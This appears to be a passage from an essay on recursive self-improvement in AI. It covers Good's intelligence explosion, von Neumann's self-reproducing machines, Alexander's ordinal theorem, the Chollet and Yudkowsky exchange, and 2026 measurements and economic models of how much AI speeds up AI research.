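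The later stage of training weakens the critics' argument, at least in mathematics. A proof checker rewards the model for a valid proof, whether or not a person would have written it, so the model's states come to serve a purpose besides predicting words. The model's lack of senses also matters less in mathematics, since people don't perceive numbers through their senses either. Searle would answer that the checker processes just the form of the symbols and doesn't understand the proofs it accepts, so training against it only makes the system better at arranging symbols.

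That answer has a consequence for new proofs. When a model repeats a textbook, one can say the meaning is the textbook author's. But nobody had meant the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about sums before GPT-6 Astra produced it. Those who deny that the model meant it have to choose between two views. One is that the disproof's symbols were about numbers only because of how mathematicians use them, and that the argument was complete and correct before anyone had thought it. The other is that there was no argument until a mathematician read one into the code.

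## AI systems that help design their successors

An AI system that helps design its successor could build into it any advantage the system has over its own makers. AlphaZero can beat its makers at chess, but it can't do this because it can't make anything. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described what might follow from machines designing machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine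 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Suppose the best machine that any person can design scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. If that machine is a better designer than any person, it can design a second machine that scores more than 100. If the second machine is a better designer still, it can design a third that scores even higher. But each gain could be half the size of the last, so that the scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on without ever reaching 200. Every machine in that series would be more intelligent than its maker, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

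Good's definition also compares the machine with any one person, whereas large teams design AI systems. A machine could be a better designer than each member of the team and still be worse than the whole team with its tools. It would then meet his definition but might not be able to design anything better than itself.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. This conflicts with an argument he gave that a machine must be more complicated than any machine it builds, because it must contain a complete description of the other machine, along with equipment to read and carry out the description. If so,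 each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

Von Neumann then showed how a machine could do the same. He imagined it floating among spare parts of about a dozen kinds. A builder constructs whatever its instructions describe, and a copier duplicates the instructions. A controller has the builder make a new machine, then puts a copy of the instructions inside it. If the instructions describe a builder, a copier and a controller, the new machine is just like the first.

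Von Neumann's design uses the instructions twice. The builder follows them, while the copier duplicates them without following them. The instructions therefore don't have to include a description of themselves, which would itself have to be described, and so on for ever.

If the instructions also describe another device, the machine builds that device along with a copy of itself. An accidental change in that part of the instructions alters the device but leaves the machine able to reproduce, much like a nonfatal mutation. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can make only simpler machines, but those above it can make equally or more complex ones. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved a similar result about a quantity called "generation rank", which in most cases falls from parent to offspring.

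According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, von Neumann wanted to know what a machine needs before its descendants can inherit improvements. He pointed out that crystals reproduce without getting more complicated, so copying alone is not the difficult part.

This removes one argument for the conservation principle, but it doesn't explain where improvements come from. As von Neumann acknowledged, the builder can make something more complicated than itself only because someone or something gives it longer instructions. His threshold concerns building, not designing. Frogs are well above it, since they reproduce, but a frog can't invent a fly-catching program. If there is a threshold for designing a better mind, as Kelly suspected, it must be much higher.

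### A theorem that favours the maker

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argued against the intelligence explosion by measuring intelligence with ordinals. Ordinals are numbers for positions in a sequence, including positions that come after infinitely many others. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The ordinal ω · 2 comes after all of those, and ω² comes much later, but there is no last ordinal.

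Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints. One that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, therefore stands for ω. A program that prints anything that doesn't stand for an ordinal doesn't stand for an ordinal itself.

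Anyone can keep adding 1, but getting from ω to ω · 2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a program that continues it. Alexander conjectured that each such leap takes more intelligence than the ones before. He therefore defined an agent's intelligence level as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program.

His agents are highly idealised. They know everything that follows from what they know, they never believe a falsehood, and they have unlimited time. Suppose one of them designs another, knows its code, and knows that it knows only truths. Then the designer must have the higher level:

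1. The designer writes a program, Q, that uses the product's code to find every program the product knows to stand for an ordinal, and prints them all.
2. Because the designer knows that the product is right about these programs, it knows that everything Q prints does stand for an ordinal.
3. So the designer knows that Q stands for an ordinal too, and this ordinal is larger than any the product knows.

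For example, if the product knows programs for all the whole numbers but none for ω, Q stands for ω. The product's level is then ω, and the designer's is at least ω + 1.

It also follows that a chain of such designers can't be endless, because ordinals can't keep getting smaller forever. Only whole numbers lie below ω, so if the second designer's level is ω and the third's is a million, at most a million more designers can follow. Even if ordinals don't measure intelligence, there can be no endless chain in which each designer knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful.

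Alexander saw his argument anticipated in a 1951 lecture by the logician Kurt Gödel, who said that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", because they can have only the properties he gave them. Gödel was discussing whether mathematics is a human creation, and he didn't apply the remark to machines. He didn't consider machines whose behaviour their builders can't fully predict to be an objection, because people build machines from existing material and not from nothing. Unlike an engineer, Gödel's creator is a total cause in Descartes's sense.

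### Where the assumptions fail

A company that trains a language model has every number in the network, so in one sense it knows the code completely, but it doesn't know that the model believes only truths. Alexander argued that a designer who wants an intelligent product will make sure that it doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods, but a designer may fail at this, or succeed without knowing it. Developers test a model on a sample of problems and find that it is usually right. That isn't enough for the theorem, because a single mistaken program in Q's output means that Q stands for no ordinal.

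Alexander accepted that real agents might misbehave. He proposed ordering each agent to state every fact it knew in a certain formal language, and then cutting it off from the outside world. He could assign levels to the agents that obeyed and made no mistakes, but admitted he could say little about the rest. These would include a language model that sometimes states falsehoods.

One might also object that a product can keep learning after its maker has finished with it. Alexander replied that at any moment the product has made only finitely many observations, so we could give the maker a list of them before comparing the two. This is a good reply for his idealised agents, which can work out all the consequences of the list at once, but a real designer may not be able to work them out at all.

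For the same reason, the theorem implies little about performance. The designer gets its larger ordinal by running the product's own code and adding one step. Similarly, an engineer could claim to know more chess than AlphaZero because she can run the program and work out one further consequence of what it finds, but she would lose to it if she played unaided. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the ordinal measure doesn't account for computation time.

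Alexander himself pointed out another exception, in which two systems could each write half of a third and keep their half secret from the other. Neither would know the third system's full code, so the theorem wouldn't prevent the third from having a higher level than either. He compared this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually for ever.

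Ordinary teams have this advantage without any secrecy, because no single engineer knows all the work that goes into a large AI system. But the theorem would apply to the two systems if we treated them as one agent that knew both halves and knew the result to be truthful. So even in this idealised setting, a product can exceed each of its makers more easily than it can exceed all of them together. Alexander's theorem supports his conclusion, which is only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

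### Civilisation as the designer

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in 2017 that the maker of any AI is civilisation as a whole. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words. What people can do today depends mostly on "externalized intelligence" such as books, mathematics and computers, much like Gregory's stored intelligence. No one working alone can design a mind greater than their own, and Chollet thought that no future AI could either, so civilisation would design them all. Civilisation had been getting better at solving problems for thousands of years, but he thought bottlenecks and diminishing returns had kept its progress roughly linear.

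Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He objected that if dependence on one's surroundings limited intelligence in this way, humans couldn't have become so much more intelligent than chimpanzees, which also depend on their surroundings. He also denied that progress had been linear, pointing to the growth of the world economy.

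Yudkowsky's best counterexample was AlphaGo Zero. Human knowledge of Go is also the work of a civilisation, and no player could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the champions, but the program did so in three days. He also mentioned a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who worked together through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Adding people to a problem may help less than expected, because they can combine their thoughts only by talking.

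AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won each practice game, with very little computation. To find out whether a new training method works, the designer of an AI system usually has to train a model with it, which takes time and expensive chips. Yudkowsky made some allowance for this. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be a very large increase.

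If civilisation is the maker, an AI system that helps to design its successor becomes part of that maker. This makes it harder for the successor to exceed its maker, which now includes a machine nearly as capable as itself. Counting the navigator's table as part of the navigator raised the standard in the same way. But an intelligence explosion requires only that civilisation, including its machines, keeps getting faster at designing the next product because it has the last one. No single product has to exceed civilisation. So an explosion could happen even if Chollet is right that civilisation is the designer.

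### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) explains that public benchmarks can't show whether AI speeds up its own development. The benchmark CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later, but that doesn't show how much faster anyone makes new discoveries. The evidence has to come from inside AI companies, so most of it is self-reported.

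On 17 September 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the figures for August:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
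| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or a smaller part of the task | Under 10 percent |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Between 64 and 74 percent |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26 percent |
| AL5 | Everything from finding a problem to putting the solution into use | None |

The company gave only a total of more than 90 percent for AL3 and above, so the first two shares are calculated by subtraction. The share that Claude led had been under 1 percent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 percent in March and reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

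To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was therefore rating its own contribution. The ratings could be fair, but outsiders would have more reason to trust them if people had independently rated some of the same tasks. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, and that they will monitor measures like this one.

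Even an accurate estimate of the share of work done by AI systems doesn't measure how much that work matters. A laboratory could hand them a quarter of its tasks and keep the few decisions that everything else depends on. At AL4, a person still gives the general instruction. Samuel would have said that this instruction made the results the person's, but Ashby would have compared the person to the stoker, whose small effort starts a much larger process.

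The share of the work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up the whole project. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 55 percent as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic said it had run into an example, with Claude producing so much code that the people reviewing it had become the bottleneck.

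Anthropic judged its overall speed more modestly than the 26 percent might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This is also self-reported. A company that sells AI has some reason to exaggerate its product's usefulness, though in a report about risks it may also have reasons to sound reassuring.

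### Is the feedback strong enough?

Two days before Anthropic published its measurements, the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no outside help. They defined "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that speeds up even when the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay the same. They reserved "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time.

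Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which improves when developers find a way to reach the same capabilities with less computing. One measure of it, the time needed to train a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-2, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Each improvement may make the next one harder or easier to find, and it also makes AI systems more capable, so they can help more with the search.

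Economists measure such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. Let s be the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of improvement, c its effect on AI capabilities, and r the effect of those capabilities on the rate of improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if

s + (c × r) > 1

Suppose s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8, which gives a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the yearly addition grows by a factor of only about 1.74, so the percentage growth rate falls. If r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the yearly addition by about 2.14, and the growth rate rises. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. AI can make up the difference only if it helps enough with the search. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues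 pointed out that Good's explosion might not follow even if machines could do all the research.

To estimate how much AI was helping, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since coding agents became available was 9 percent per point. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and a 15 percent gain by about 4.

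Cunningham and colleagues described this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is independent of the AI companies, but it doesn't measure their progress directly, because the 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. To improve the calculation, they asked the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances come from AI. They saw ample evidence that the return from each point had been rising, and did not rule out that it would pass the threshold soon.

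Passing the threshold might not lead to lasting acceleration, because the elasticities can change. AI systems may write code very quickly but judge poorly which experiments are worth running, so human researchers would remain the bottleneck. Progress could also stall for lack of chips or good data. But better AI could earn money to buy more chips and data, which would add another feedback loop.

AI systems could still exceed their predecessors while staying below the threshold. They could keep improving as companies hired more researchers and bought more chips, and each system could still contribute to the next. But the acceleration would depend on these outside resources, much as the wheel in Lille depended on the track and the clock to improve.

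Faster progress might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished skill at AI research from the broader abilities that most other work requires. AI systems might get steadily better at reducing the cost of training their successors without getting much better at running a hospital. A successor would then surpass its maker mainly in AI research.
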